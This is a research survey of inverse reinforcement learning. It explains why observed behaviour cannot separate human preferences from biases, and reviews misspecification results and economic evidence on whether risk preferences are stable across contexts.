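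In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Mindermann and Armstrong show that favoring the simplest pair of planner and reward doesn't select the right one. They measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Running the planner of any compatible pair on its reward gives the person's policy, so the pair's program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. But adding a few lines to the policy's program produces a compatible pair whose planner always follows that policy and whose reward is always zero. This pair contains no information about what the person wants, yet its program is within a few lines of the shortest possible.

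The planner in that pair can contain the compact process that generates her behaviour, including her desires, as long as all of it counts as "planner" and none of it as "reward". It doesn't have to be a giant list of responses. Making the description shorter therefore doesn't move anything between the planner and the reward.

The opposite reward is no easier to exclude. Putting a minus sign on both the planner and the reward turns a sensible pair into its reverse. A programmer can write "minimise the cost" about as easily as "maximise the reward", so a preference for short programs does little to rule out the reversed pair.

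Both results hold for programming languages in which such small changes take little code. Someone could invent a language in which the correct pair is a single symbol, but they would need to know the correct pair first.

Mindermann and Armstrong also conjecture that the pair people would accept as a fair description of someone is considerably more complex than the degenerate pairs. Part of their case is that a fair description must quantify every bias. For instance, researchers have found that the last digits of people's social security numbers affect how much they will pay for goods, and that the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The other part is that judgements of rationality vary between cultures, between people in the same culture, and within one person depending on the order of the questions. A description that settles all of these matters contains information that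 the behaviour alone does not. The conjecture is plausible, but the main problem doesn't depend on it, since a machine that can't tell a reward from its opposite already can't reliably learn what people want.

### Why more tasks don't help

A change of environment can expose a false reward left by potential shaping, but not a false planner. When the commuter's employer introduces flexible hours, the planner that picks the worst option under the reversed reward makes the same new choice that she does. This happens in every task because the two reversals cancel. The planner that ignores its reward can encode her responses to all tasks as easily as her responses to one. Requiring a single reward across tasks does cause some difficulty for the reward that gives a point for each action she takes, because she may act differently in the same place after the roadworks begin. But that reward still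 works if the description of the state includes the roadworks.

New tasks do eliminate particular pairs of planner and reward. For example, observing the commuter with flexible hours would test whether they overestimate jams by a fixed amount. But the theorem shows that for every reward, some planner still fits the behavior, so what the machine can learn depends on which planners it starts with.

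Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with earlier work by Owain Evans and colleagues, who simulated people walking around a small town with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and a chain of doughnut stores. Some of the simulated people gave in to temptation when they passed a doughnut store, and some didn't know which restaurants were open. Evans and colleagues inferred both the preferences and the type of planner with decent accuracy, but they considered only six planners, none of them anti-rational. Even then, some of the conclusions left more than one explanation open, such as that a person either made very noisy choices or was naive about temptation.

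### Learning the biases from thousands of tasks

If a short list of planners is too restrictive and an unlimited one is hopeless, a machine might learn the planner from data under only mild assumptions. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tests this idea most directly.

Their example of the problem is a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several late nights. A Boltzmann-rational model can't distinguish underestimating the work from wanting to finish late. A model that attributes the delay to short-sightedness might infer that she enjoys writing at night. A machine trying to help her on that basis would delete the draft so that she could write it again.

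They simulated people moving around grids of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which carried a positive or negative reward. One simulated person planned optimally and five had biases:

- A naive procrastinator discounted the future so steeply at short range that a small reward nearby could tempt her away from a larger one, and she didn't see this coming.
- A sophisticated procrastinator had the same weakness but planned around it, for example by taking a longer route that avoided the temptation.
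- An overconfident planner underestimated the risk of slipping onto a bad square.
- An underconfident planner overestimated it.
- A myopic planner couldn't see distant rewards at all.

Each of the six also had a noisy version that followed the Boltzmann rule, which made 12 in total.

The planner was a neural network that took a map and a reward and produced a policy. Shah and colleagues could train the network with the rewards fixed, train the rewards with the network fixed, or train both together. They assumed that each person used the same planner in all 8,000 of her grids, but that the rewards could differ between grids. This reverses the setup of the identifiability theorems, where the reward stays the same and the environment changes.

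A shared planner still allows the reversed pair, so the researchers tried two additional assumptions. In one setting, they gave the network the true rewards for 7,000 grids, and it learned the biases from those before inferring the rewards for the other 1,000. In the other, they gave it no true rewards but first trained it to imitate a simulated optimal planner, so it started near optimal and then adjusted to fit the biased behaviour.

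They scored each method by planning optimally with the inferred reward and counting how much of the maximum true reward this earned. They also measured how well each method predicted the person's actions when the rewards stayed the same but the walls moved. These are the averages over the 12 simulated people:

| Method | True reward earned (%) | Actions predicted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained to plan optimally | 67.0 | 59 |
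| Network trained to be Boltzmann-rational | 79.7 | 59 |
| Planner learned from grids with known rewards | 89.5 | 60 |
| Planner learned from a near-optimal start | 86.4 | 61 |
| Planner and reward learned together, with no such start | 2.6 | 69 |
| Exact planning algorithm instead of a network | 71.9 | 24 |

Learning the biases did beat assuming the wrong ones. But the fifth row matters most for the hope behind large-scale IRL, because a researcher who chose among these methods by their predictions would have picked the worst reward. With no assumption linking behaviour to reward, the method in that row predicted actions on unseen maps better than any other for all 12 people. Yet its rewards earned only 2.6 per cent whichever person the network had watched, which suggests that they had little to do with what that person wanted. The exact algorithm earned 98.1 per cent of the reward when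 the person was optimal, but predicted only about a quarter of her actions. Several actions are often equally good, which keeps all the prediction scores down.

The gain from learning the biases was small for two reasons. First, the network was an imperfect planner, so it lost some of the reward whatever it learned. For the optimal person, it recovered about 87 per cent of the reward, while the exact algorithm recovered 98.1 per cent. The exact algorithm also did better for every biased person whose choices weren't noisy, though it recovered only 8.7 per cent for the simplest noisy one. Second, most of the simulated people were close to optimal, so assuming near-optimality was already a good guess. Knowing the true rewards for 7,000 grids added only three percentage points on average, and all of that gain came from the two noisy procrastinators. For the other ten people, the method without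 known rewards did slightly better, at 88.4 per cent against 87.7.

The test was also lenient. Shah told the podcast host Daniel Filan that success mostly depended on finding the square with the highest reward. A general utility function would have to be accurate about far more than that.

Shah and colleagues call the shared planner a strong assumption, since people probably have different rules of thumb, and so different biases, in different kinds of task. The identifiability theorems imply that the tasks should differ as much as possible to pin down a reward, but learning the planner requires tasks similar enough that the person makes the same mistakes in all of them. A person who misjudges traffic may be an excellent judge of house prices, and watching her buy a house won't correct a model of how she drives.

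### Where the known rewards come from

The network's weakness was fixable. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) skip the planner and train a model to infer reward directly from behaviour, using examples where they know both. On the benchmark from Shah and colleagues, this came close to the maximum score for every type of simulated person. Schwarzer and colleagues suspect that learning a planner and then running it backwards had held the earlier method back.

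Their method can also infer rewards from behaviour that no ordinary IRL method could use. In one set of tests, a simulated robot arm reached towards a point away from its goal, in the extreme case the mirror image of the goal. In another, the arm showed where an object should go by gesturing towards the place, without ever touching the object. A robot trained on the rewards inferred from these gestures got 82 per cent of the way to the goal on average, compared with 90 per cent for one trained on the true reward and no progress for standard imitation methods.

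The arm that reaches for the mirror image is close to the anti-rational planner from the impossibility theorem. The method handles it easily because the training data, from up to 1,280 tasks, pair each movement with the true goal, which the simulator supplies. Schwarzer and colleagues say that the behaviour must come from the same source in training and in use, and that getting rewards from anything other than a simulator is an open problem. More data would improve the method, but those data would also have to include the true goals.

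Researchers can sometimes arrange to know part of a person's reward. Filan describes a trick from economics, paying participants in lottery tickets. If you assume that someone wants a ticket more than nothing, and that she maximises expected utility, then two tickets are worth exactly twice as much to her as one. Amin and colleagues' machine avoids the reversed reward in the same way, by adding task rewards that the person is assumed to want. The assumption is very safe for lottery tickets, but it is hard to see what researchers could assume as safely about family, freedom or the distant future. People's errors on those questions are likely to be different, and nobody has a list of correct answers to train on.

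### When a bias makes behaviour more informative

Errors can help reveal what a person wants. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated a driver merging into traffic. A driver who plans well ahead merges between the same two cars whether or not she cares about speed, so her behaviour reveals almost nothing about her preference. A short-sighted driver tries to overtake by leaving the road if she cares a lot about speed, and merges normally if she doesn't. With four possible rewards, watching the short-sighted driver removed about half of the uncertainty about which reward she had, while watching the far-sighted one removed less than one per cent.

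They found the same effect in small random environments, where they altered the standard planning equation to produce eight kinds of irrationality. At some strength, seven of these let the machine learn more about the reward than rational behaviour did. Biases can help because people with different desires, who would often do the same thing if they were rational, may make different mistakes.

In these simulations, Chan and colleagues gave the machine the right type of bias. Even when they gave it the wrong strength, it usually still did better than a machine that assumed Boltzmann-rationality. So an approximate planner may be good enough, but someone has to supply it. The researchers chose not to learn about biases from real people because an experimenter who asked people to act and also to report their rewards would have to decide how far to trust the reports. If she were wrong about which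 irrationalities affected the reports, she couldn't discover the mistake from the data.

### Newer attempts

Researchers have kept looking for weaker assumptions that can still separate what people want from their mistakes. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) uses no specific model of error and requires only a limit, declared in advance, on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible performance. This limit rules out the anti-rational planner. The method finds the set of rewards consistent with each demonstrator's behavior and keeps those that appear in every set. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) treats some errors as lapses of attention. The robot works out which features the person seems to have neglected and asks for new demonstrations that focus on them. It interprets both batches using the same reward but assumes the person took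 a different level of care in each. This approach presumes that people show more of what they want when they concentrate.

*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies errors in how people perceive results. Suppose someone is trying out cold remedies. One of them works 30 per cent of the time, but she counts half of its failures as successes, so in her experience it works 65 per cent of the time. Biechy and colleagues prove that her choices follow the same pattern as those of someone who perceives results accurately and whose remedy really does work 65 per cent of the time. An observer who sees only their choices therefore can't tell the two people apart, however long the observer watches. In simulations, classifiers with 10,000 histories of each type did no better than chance, but an observer who could also see the real outcomes told them apart.

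Biechy and colleagues then let the observer intervene. A person with confirmation bias dismisses an option's failures more readily the surer she already is of it, so the observer can test for the bias by making an option she trusts fail repeatedly. A biased person keeps choosing it after an unbiased one would have given up. Separating the two types with 90 per cent reliability took 16 rounds when the observer also dictated the person's choices, and 27 when it didn't. But the result depends on the researcher considering only these two types, and someone might keep choosing a failing option out of habit or loyalty. They add that real users would not tolerate 16 failures in a row and that a real system should never fabricate outcomes.

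### People seem to manage it

One objection is that people work out each other's goals every day and allow for each other's mistakes. For example, people who see a friend walk into a glass door don't conclude that she wanted to.

Mindermann and Armstrong accept this and conclude that people must rely on something besides the behaviour they see, since the theorem applies to human observers as much as to machines. They call these extra beliefs *normative assumptions*. They are beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and no observation of behaviour could establish them. One example is the assumption that people act nearly optimally. Another might be that a person who swears after doing something probably didn't mean to do it. People often agree in their judgements of one another, so they presumably share many of these assumptions, perhaps because they have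 similar minds.

So workable assumptions exist, and a machine might learn them by studying how people interpret each other, which novels and conversations record in great detail. That would be an advance over studying actions alone, but the machine would be adopting human judgements about error and would need a reason to think them correct. Mindermann and Armstrong cite a study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. The judgements are also most reliable for mistakes about things like glass doors, while ambitious value learning requires them to be reliable for career choices and public policy, where people disagree about what counts as a mistake.

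Assumptions can also come from theory. Some cognitive scientists explain biases as sensible shortcuts for a mind with limited time and computing power, which would let us predict errors in advance. Mindermann and Armstrong think this could work in principle but is extremely difficult in practice. When the theory explains a bias as a good solution for our ancestors' environment, it also treats evolution's goals as roughly our own, which Mindermann and Armstrong reject.

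### Asking, reflecting and looking inside

If a machine asks the commuter why she avoids the motorway and she says that she hates being late, her answer is one more action in the formal framework. The complete table already contains everything she would say, so the worst-option planner reproduces her words as accurately as her driving. Her answer helps only if the machine also assumes that she is sincere and knows her own reasons. That assumption is often reasonable, and Shah expects a helpful AI system to rely on it heavily. He told Filan that a system asked to design a city should read about cities, survey the future residents and keep checking its plans with the client, and that inference from demonstrations would be much less than a fifth of the work. By then he was fairly confident that perfectly optimising a reward learned only from behaviour would not be good enough.

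What people say about themselves is unreliable in some of the same ways as what they do. They overlook some of their own biases, and the values they state change with the order of the questions. The machine can try to improve the answers by giving people better information and time to think. It could show the commuter that the motorway jams only one day in five and see whether she changes her route. If she does, she was probably misinformed.

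This method treats her choice after reflection as closer to what she wants than her choice before it. Few people would object when reflection means learning simple facts about traffic, but the right approach is less clear when it means hearing arguments. The psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave people a puzzle about risky choices in which the intuitive answers break a standard rule of rational choice. Participants disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds when the researchers argued for one side. A machine has to decide whether those people discovered their real preference or yielded to a persuasive speaker, and it could get a different answer from them by presenting the arguments differently.

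The impossibility theorem concerns machines that see only behaviour, so evidence from the brain could help distinguish processes that produce identical behaviour but differ inside. A brain scan good enough to trace how someone reaches a decision could show that she predicts outcomes and compares them, which would count against a planner that ignores its reward. It might even reveal desires that she never acts on or mentions. But the researcher would still have to decide which parts of the process to call wanting and which to call error. If one circuit pushes her towards a slice of cake and another holds her back for the sake of her health, the scan can measure the strength of each, but the researcher still needs a normative assumption to decide which one reflects what she wants.

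## What does more data do when the model of human behaviour is wrong?

Any model of human error that a researcher supplies will be at least slightly wrong. Skalse and Abate point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that a complete account of how preferences lead to behaviour would answer many of the main questions in cognitive science and behavioural psychology. A model is *misspecified* when the process that produced the data is not among those it allows. More data can then increase a machine's confidence in a wrong answer.

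Many IRL systems choose a reward by *maximum likelihood*, which means they pick the reward under which the assumed model of human behaviour makes the recorded choices most probable. If the model is correct, enough data will lead to the true reward or to one that produces the same behaviour. If the model is wrong, there may be no reward that matches the data, and the system picks the reward that comes closest on average across the records. The result therefore depends on which situations the records contain.

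### Ten pounds now or fifteen later

Suppose a person always takes £10 today over £15 in a week, but always takes £15 in five weeks over £10 in four. Experimenters have found reversals like this, and *hyperbolic discounting* can explain them. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) defines it as dividing a reward that is *t* steps away by 1 + *kt*. With *k* at 1 and time in weeks, £15 in a week counts as 7.5, which is less than 10. When both payments come four weeks later, the £15 counts as 2.5 and the £10 as 2. The usual exponential discounting can't produce the reversal, because the extra four weeks shrink both payments by the same factor.

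Now suppose a researcher fits a model with no discounting at all. Its only unknown is Δ, the utility of £15 minus the utility of £10, and it gives the probability of choosing £15 as

σ(Δ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ))

This is the Boltzmann rule for two options with the temperature at 1. The best-fitting Δ makes σ(Δ) equal to the share of all records in which she took the £15. If 90 per cent of the records are immediate choices, that share is 10 per cent, and Δ = ln(0.1/0.9), or about −2.2. The table shows the estimate for three mixes of records, with the standard error the researcher would calculate.

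| Immediate choices in the records | Δ from 100 records | Δ from 10,000 records |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | −2.2 ± 0.33 | −2.2 ± 0.03 |
| 50% | 0 ± 0.20 | 0 ± 0.02 |
| 10% | +2.2 ± 0.33 | +2.2 ± 0.03 |

She is the same person in every row, but the mix of tasks determines the inferred value. More records only narrow the error bars. A shop that sees mostly immediate choices would infer that she prefers £10 over £15, while a pension provider would infer the opposite, and both would become more certain with more data. If they pooled their records, the inferred preference would depend on which had contributed more.

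The error is easy to miss if the researcher checks only overall accuracy. With Δ at −2.2, the model predicts that she will take the £10, which is correct for 90 per cent of the records. But a machine that used this estimate to manage her savings, where every payment is well in the future, would take £10 over £15 each time, although she would have chosen the £15.

### Wrong about actions, information and plans

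Besides getting discounting wrong, a model can make similar errors about what people can do, what they know and what they are working towards, as Steinhardt and Evans describe in an essay on the AI Alignment Forum.

If a machine wrongly assumes that an action was available to someone, it may infer that she dislikes that action. For example, if the slip road to the motorway is closed and the machine has no data on the closure, it will treat every morning a commuter spends on the back roads as further evidence that she hates motorways. It can also be unclear what counts as an action. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a video in which someone attacks a pilot, who hits back by reflex. Labelling this as the pilot's choice assumes something about how his mind works, and the video can't show whether that assumption is correct.

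Mistakes about what a person knows have similar effects. If someone walks to a café without knowing it has closed, a machine that assumes she knew infers that she wanted a walk. If someone else keeps forgetting his password and resetting it, the machine might infer that he intends to keep resetting it. More records of the same behaviour would strengthen both conclusions.

To show what happens with plans, Steinhardt and Evans simulated a procrastinator called Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task such as writing a paper. She loses 1 point for doing the work and gains a reward *R* for finishing, minus a tiny amount for each day of delay. A perfectly rational person would do the task on the first day or not at all, but Alice waits until the last day.

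They inferred *R* with two models. One assumed that Alice chooses optimally apart from some random noise, and the other also allowed for hyperbolic discounting. After Alice had waited six days, the first model implied with high confidence that *R* was less than the cost of the work, and so that Alice didn't care about the task. The second model never implied this with confidence.

For six days, each observation had made the first model's wrong estimate of *R* look more certain. When Alice finally did the work, the estimate rose only to about what the researchers had assumed before the first day. The model could not represent procrastination, so it attributed the whole sequence to very noisy choices, which are weak evidence of what someone wants.

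### Ninety-nine boring days

Suppose someone spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. Steinhardt and Evans point out that a model in which she simply enjoys boring tasks predicts 99 per cent of her actions correctly. A model that includes her goal could predict all of them, but a few mistakes about the details of her plan would push its accuracy below 99 per cent.

Maximum likelihood can lead to the same choice. Suppose the first model assigns a probability of 0.99 to her doing the boring task on any day. The second has the right goal but is vague about the details, so it assigns a probability of 0.94 to whatever she does each day. The first model fits the 100 days better, by odds of about 1.8 to 1. After ten such projects, the odds in its favour are about 350 to 1. That model would still predict that she will keep doing the boring task when someone offers her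 a short cut to the goal.

Steinhardt and Evans think it is reasonable to expect richer data on behaviour to favour a model with the right goal, but they would not rely on it. For example, the way a student studies, such as which chapters she skips, shows that she is preparing for an exam, so a model that assigns her that goal should predict the details of her behaviour better. However, linguists had good grounds to think that sentences have a tree structure, yet language models built on that structure predicted text less well than models that ignored it.

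They suggest giving extra weight to the predictions most closely tied to the reward, such as what she does on day 100. But someone has to work out which predictions those are, and the data needed to test them may be missing. A website's logs might show a student reading course notes every evening but are less likely to show whether she passed the exam or got a job afterwards.

### Which mistakes the standard models tolerate

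Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how wrong the standard models of behaviour can be before the conclusions drawn from them fail. They assumed unlimited data, so the algorithm has the person's exact policy and picks a reward that would produce it under the assumed model. They then asked whether this reward has the same best policies as the true reward or, more strictly, whether both rank all policies in the same order.

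The assumption that people act optimally is not robust to any error. The Boltzmann-rational model is more robust. If only the temperature is wrong, the learned reward still ranks every policy correctly, because the error multiplies the whole reward by a constant. This holds only if the temperature is the same throughout. If people are more careful in some tasks than in others, as in the earlier dead-end example, the error can change the ranking. The Boltzmann model also leads to the right best policy when people make other kinds of mistake, as long as they are always most likely to take the best action. The entropy-regularised model is robust to a wrong value for the bonus that people get for varying their choices.

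So the Boltzmann model can account for people who make random mistakes, but not for people who consistently choose the worse option in some situations. The person who always takes £10 today over £15 in a week is in the second group if waiting is better for her.

None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong dynamics. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, when they rank all policies in the same order, to 1, when they rank them in opposite orders. Unrelated rewards are about 0.5 apart. The paper proves that if the discount factor or the dynamics are wrong by any amount, however small, there is no guarantee that the learned reward will be within any distance less than 0.5 of the true one. In 2022 Skalse and Abate had expected that if these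 were nearly right, the learned reward would be nearly right too.

The reason is that potential shaping depends on the discount factor. Suppose someone can go straight to her destination or stop on the way. Take any reward, add 920 points for reaching the stop, and subtract 1,000 points for leaving it one step later. With a discount factor of 0.92, the two changes cancel, so a machine that assumes 0.92 can't distinguish the altered reward from the original. If her discount factor is really 0.90, the delayed loss counts as only 900, and the altered reward makes the stop 20 points more attractive. That could outweigh all her real reasons for going straight. Even with a smaller error in the discount factor, larger added and subtracted amounts would have the same effect.

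For the dynamics, Skalse and Abate use a grid with a slippery floor, where someone who tries to step right is equally likely to move straight right, up and right, or down and right. One reward might give 1 point for each move, while another might take away 1 point for moving straight right and give 2 points for each diagonal. Both average 1 point on the slippery floor, so the person behaves the same way under either. On a dry floor, where they always go straight, the first reward favours stepping right and the second discourages it.

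These are worst-case results. A model fails the test if it badly confuses even one pair of rewards, and the rewards in these examples are contrived. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that ruling out such rewards in advance could remove some of the problem. In an extreme case, if researchers know that only one step carries any reward, the discount factor no longer affects which policy is best. But this helps only if the true reward is among those that remain, and researchers can be much more confident of that for parking a car than for everything a person cares about. More realistic models of behaviour are unlikely to solve the problem by themselves, because the proofs use only features that almost any sensible model would share.

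### When better models do help

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more hopeful conclusion, but their first result is negative. They show that in any task with a continuous range of actions, for any set of demonstrations, a person could behave almost exactly as the model assumes yet have a reward very different from the inferred one.

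For instance, suppose someone sets a dial between 0 and 1. He generally prefers low settings but wildly overrates one very narrow band near 1. If the only recorded choice falls in that band, the machine infers that he likes high settings. Hong and colleagues consider such cases unlikely, because the person's bias has to fall exactly on the recorded actions. More choices from this person would help, because most of them would be low.

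They then prove that, under certain conditions, the error in the reward is limited by the error in the model:

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between the assumed and actual policies

The divergence measures how far apart the two sets of action probabilities are, and *c* is a constant that depends on how sharply those probabilities respond to the reward. The right-hand side doesn't include the number of demonstrations, so once there is plenty of data, the researcher can lower this limit only by improving the model.

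The main condition is that as a reward rises steadily, an action that has become less attractive must not become attractive again. If someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, making the chocolate better shouldn't make her switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues found that even a grid of nine squares can violate this condition, because going up is the best move when the unknown reward is low or high, but not when it is in between.

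Hong and colleagues also tested the idea in three small grids, with simulated people who either underestimated how often their moves would go astray or cared too little about the future. The error in the inferred reward rose gradually as the bias grew. Ten real people then played a game that involved landing a spacecraft on a pad. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate the players and blended it with a near-optimal one to make models of varying accuracy. Models closer to the players' behaviour gave better inferences about where the players were trying to land.

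This is good evidence that improving a model of human error helps in a narrow task. But each experiment had only one unknown number, such as the position of the landing pad, so no second unknown could compensate for an error in the first. The researchers could also build an accurate model of the players because they knew where the pad was. In their proofs, they assume that exactly one reward fits the data best, which Skalse and Abate say is false in most real cases. Hong and colleagues warn that anyone who relies on their limit when its conditions don't hold could get a disastrously wrong reward without knowing it.

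### Can varied tasks expose a wrong model?

More data from a single environment may never show that the model of human behaviour is wrong. Skalse and Abate note that any policy that gives every action some probability is exactly what a Boltzmann-rational person would follow under some reward. A Boltzmann-rational model therefore fits such a policy perfectly, however irrational the person is.

Adding environments changes this, provided the reward has to stay the same across them. In the earlier example, the 30 equations for 40 unknowns always have a solution, but a second environment adds 30 equations and no unknowns. If the model of human behaviour is right, one reward satisfies all 60 equations, but if it is wrong and the environments are different enough, usually no reward does.

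The person choosing between £10 and £15 shows how the test works. Taken separately, her choices fit a strong preference for £10 when it is immediate and a strong preference for £15 when both payments are delayed. If the researcher requires one Δ for both situations, the best fit to the first mix of records predicts that she will take the £15 about 10 per cent of the time in each. She actually never takes it when the £10 is immediate and always takes it when both payments are delayed. The researcher can easily see this failure by comparing the predictions with her choices separately for each kind of task.

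The test is no longer informative if the researcher resolves each conflict by letting the reward depend on the task, because such a reward can fit any behaviour.

A wrong model can also pass the test if it is wrong in the same way everywhere. The impossibility result from the previous section guarantees that such models exist, and some of them are ordinary. Steinhardt and Evans describe Bob, a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if a completely effective treatment were available, perhaps because he is in denial about the risks or thinks he would start again anyway. The theory that Bob values smoking predicts his behaviour across a wide range of imagined situations. Steinhardt and Evans conclude that even an endless series of such situations would not let a standard IRL system learn his true values. People who doubt that Bob values smoking rely on a normative assumption based on what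 they know about addiction.

### Why finding the misfit doesn't repair the model

Suppose the test reveals a conflict and the researcher blames exponential discounting. Skalse and Abate show that replacing it with hyperbolic discounting still leaves the researcher with a choice. In their example, buying a gym membership is worth −1 point, exercising is worth −16 and the later benefits are worth 30. With the discount parameter *k* set to 1, the whole plan looks worthwhile from home: −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1. Once the person is at the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she would rather go home.

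She might deal with this in at least three ways. A *resolute* person sticks to her original plan, so she buys the membership and exercises. A *naive* person buys the membership but then goes home instead of exercising. A *sophisticated* person expects that she would do the same, so she never buys it. The last two resemble the procrastinators that Shah and colleagues simulated. All three have the same reward and discount the future in the same way. Someone who never joins a gym might be sophisticated and care a great deal about her fitness, or she might not care about it at all.

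Even the right choice among the three may not be enough. Suppose the machine knows that she is naive and knows exactly how she discounts. It wants to advise her as a more patient person would, with a discount factor of 0.9. Here are two rewards it might consider:

| | Values fitness | Likes being a member |
|---|---|---|
| Buying the membership | −1 | +1 |
| Exercising | −16 | −2 |
| Benefits of exercise | +30 | +2 |
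| Value of exercising, to her at the gym | −1 | −1 |
| Value of exercising, to a patient person at the gym | +11 | −0.2 |

Under either reward, buying the membership is worth 1 point to her when she is at home and exercising is worth −1 when she is at the gym, so she behaves the same way. But a patient adviser should tell her to exercise under the first reward and to go home under the second. Skalse and Abate prove that this kind of ambiguity arises for every reward in nearly all environments of this type, unless the two ways of discounting agree about the next step. Their proof covers one environment at a time, so watching her elsewhere might separate the two rewards. For example, if someone offered her the benefits without the exercise, the price she would pay would show how much she values them.

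The choice between £10 and £15 can also go wrong for reasons unrelated to discounting. Each explanation in the next table accounts for all her choices.

| Why she takes £10 today over £15 in a week | What would serve her better |
|---|---|
| Immediate money tempts her, and she regrets it later | £15 |
| She has a bill to pay today | £10 |
| She thinks 40 per cent of promised payments never arrive, and she is right | £10 |
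| She thinks the same, but the payments are reliable | £15 |

Further tasks could rule out some of these explanations. The machine could offer her a guaranteed payment, or wait until she has no bills due. But it would have to include an explanation among its hypotheses before it could design a test for it, and the misfit would look the same whichever explanation was true. A test also might not settle what to do about temptation. The naive person in the gym example wanted to exercise when she was at home, but an hour later she didn't, so the machine would need another normative assumption to decide which preference to act on.

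## Is there one human utility function to find, and whose would it be?

The person who plans at home to exercise and then skips the gym may have one reward function and follow it badly, or no single function may describe what she wants. The methods for combining tasks assume that a person has the same reward function in every task. Economists have tested a version of this assumption because many of their models rely on it.

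Any such test has to restrict what the function can depend on. A utility function over whole histories could treat £500 lost to a car repair differently from £500 lost to a burst pipe, and with enough such distinctions it would fit any choices. Economists often assume that people care about their total wealth, however they gain or lose it, and that each extra pound matters a little less than the last. Someone like this dislikes financial risk, and she should dislike it equally whether she is insuring her car, her house or her dental care.

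### One employee, six decisions

Einav, Finkelstein and colleagues (2012), in *How General Are Risk Preferences*, studied 12,752 employees of the aluminium company Alcoa, which had introduced a new set of benefits in 2004. Each employee chose a level of insurance for health care, prescription drugs, dental care, short-term disability and long-term disability, and decided how much of their pension contributions to put in the safest funds. The options within each decision differed almost entirely in how much financial risk the employee kept. For example, the riskiest health plan had a $3,000 deductible for a family, while the safest had none.

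The researchers could therefore rank the options from riskiest to safest without modelling anyone's utility. They then checked whether employees who were more cautious than their colleagues in one decision were also more cautious in the others. They tended to be, but only slightly. The average correlation was between 0.16 and 0.26, depending on the method, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The table gives some of the individual results, and its last column converts each correlation into a probability, assuming that attitudes follow a bell curve. This is the chance that, of two employees, the one who is more cautious in one decision is also more cautious in the other. If there were no relationship, the chance would be 50 per cent.

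| Pair of decisions | Correlation | Same employee more cautious in both |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term and long-term disability | 0.77 | 78% |
| Health and prescription drugs | 0.55 | 69% |
| Health and short-term disability | 0.29 | 59% |
| Health and pension | 0.06 | 52% |

A person's attitude to risk carries over between similar decisions. Someone's other insurance choices predicted a given insurance choice about four times as well as detailed demographic facts did. But the pension decision had almost no connection with the rest, even though it was also purely about money. A single level of risk aversion could explain all six choices for just over 30 per cent of employees, and the researchers reached even that figure only by letting the general level of caution across all employees differ from one decision to another.

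The link between health and pension choices was stronger among employees with high wages (0.08, against 0.03 for low wages) and among those who adjusted their pension investments during the year. Einav and colleagues suggest that these employees may have more consistent attitudes to risk, or may make fewer mistakes in acting on them. The problem of separating reward from planner therefore also affects the question of whether there is one reward at all. The researchers doubt that anyone could robustly test whether people are completely consistent, because the test would also depend on assumptions about what each person believed and how they used those beliefs.

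An earlier study accepted such assumptions to test consistency more strictly. Suppose a household has a 5 per cent chance each year of a claim on its house and the same chance of a claim on its car. It pays an extra $15 a year to reduce its share of any claim on the house by $250, which saves it only $12.50 a year on average, but turns down the same offer for its car. No single level of caution about money explains both decisions. Barseghyan, Prince and Teitelbaum (2011), in *Are Risk Preferences Stable Across Contexts*, tested for this pattern in insurance data and rejected the hypothesis of stable preferences. Many households were more cautious about their homes than about their cars. However, the test assumed that households knew their own chances of a claim. A household with stable preferences could make the same choices if it overestimated the risk of burst pipes.

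The size of the stakes also matters. Barseghyan, Teitelbaum and Xu (2018), in *Different Contexts*, compared choices about three kinds of property insurance and two kinds of liability insurance. Households that were more cautious than others in one context tended to be more cautious in another if the stakes were similar, but not if the stakes were very different in size. Differences in wealth and access to credit did not seem to explain this. This pattern is a bad sign for ambitious value learning, which would use data mostly from small decisions to guide very large ones.

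### Risk and patience outside insurance

Studies that go beyond insurance find even less agreement. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combined 358 measures of risk preference from 579,114 people. Some measures asked people how willing they were to take risks, some asked how often they did risky things such as drinking or smoking, and the rest gave them tasks such as choosing between lotteries. The average correlation between two measures was 0.17, and between measures of different types it was about 0.1 or less.

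How well two measures agreed depended much more on whether they were of the same type and concerned the same area of life than on how reliable they were. Differences in reliability accounted for less than 1 per cent of the variation in agreement, even though about three quarters of the variation between people in the lottery-style tasks was random error.

People's descriptions of themselves are more consistent. In the data from Bagaïni and colleagues, self-rated willingness to take risks in one area correlated at 0.41 on average with self-ratings in others. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) cites research that found correlations of about 0.5 across areas of life, with a single factor explaining about 60 per cent of the variation. That is the best evidence here for a general attitude to risk, but some of the agreement may come from how people answer questions, since a person who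 gives high ratings to everything would look like a consistent risk-taker. *Measuring time and risk preferences* found that people's measured attitudes were very stable over time and matched the financial decisions they reported, but had little connection with their decisions in other areas.

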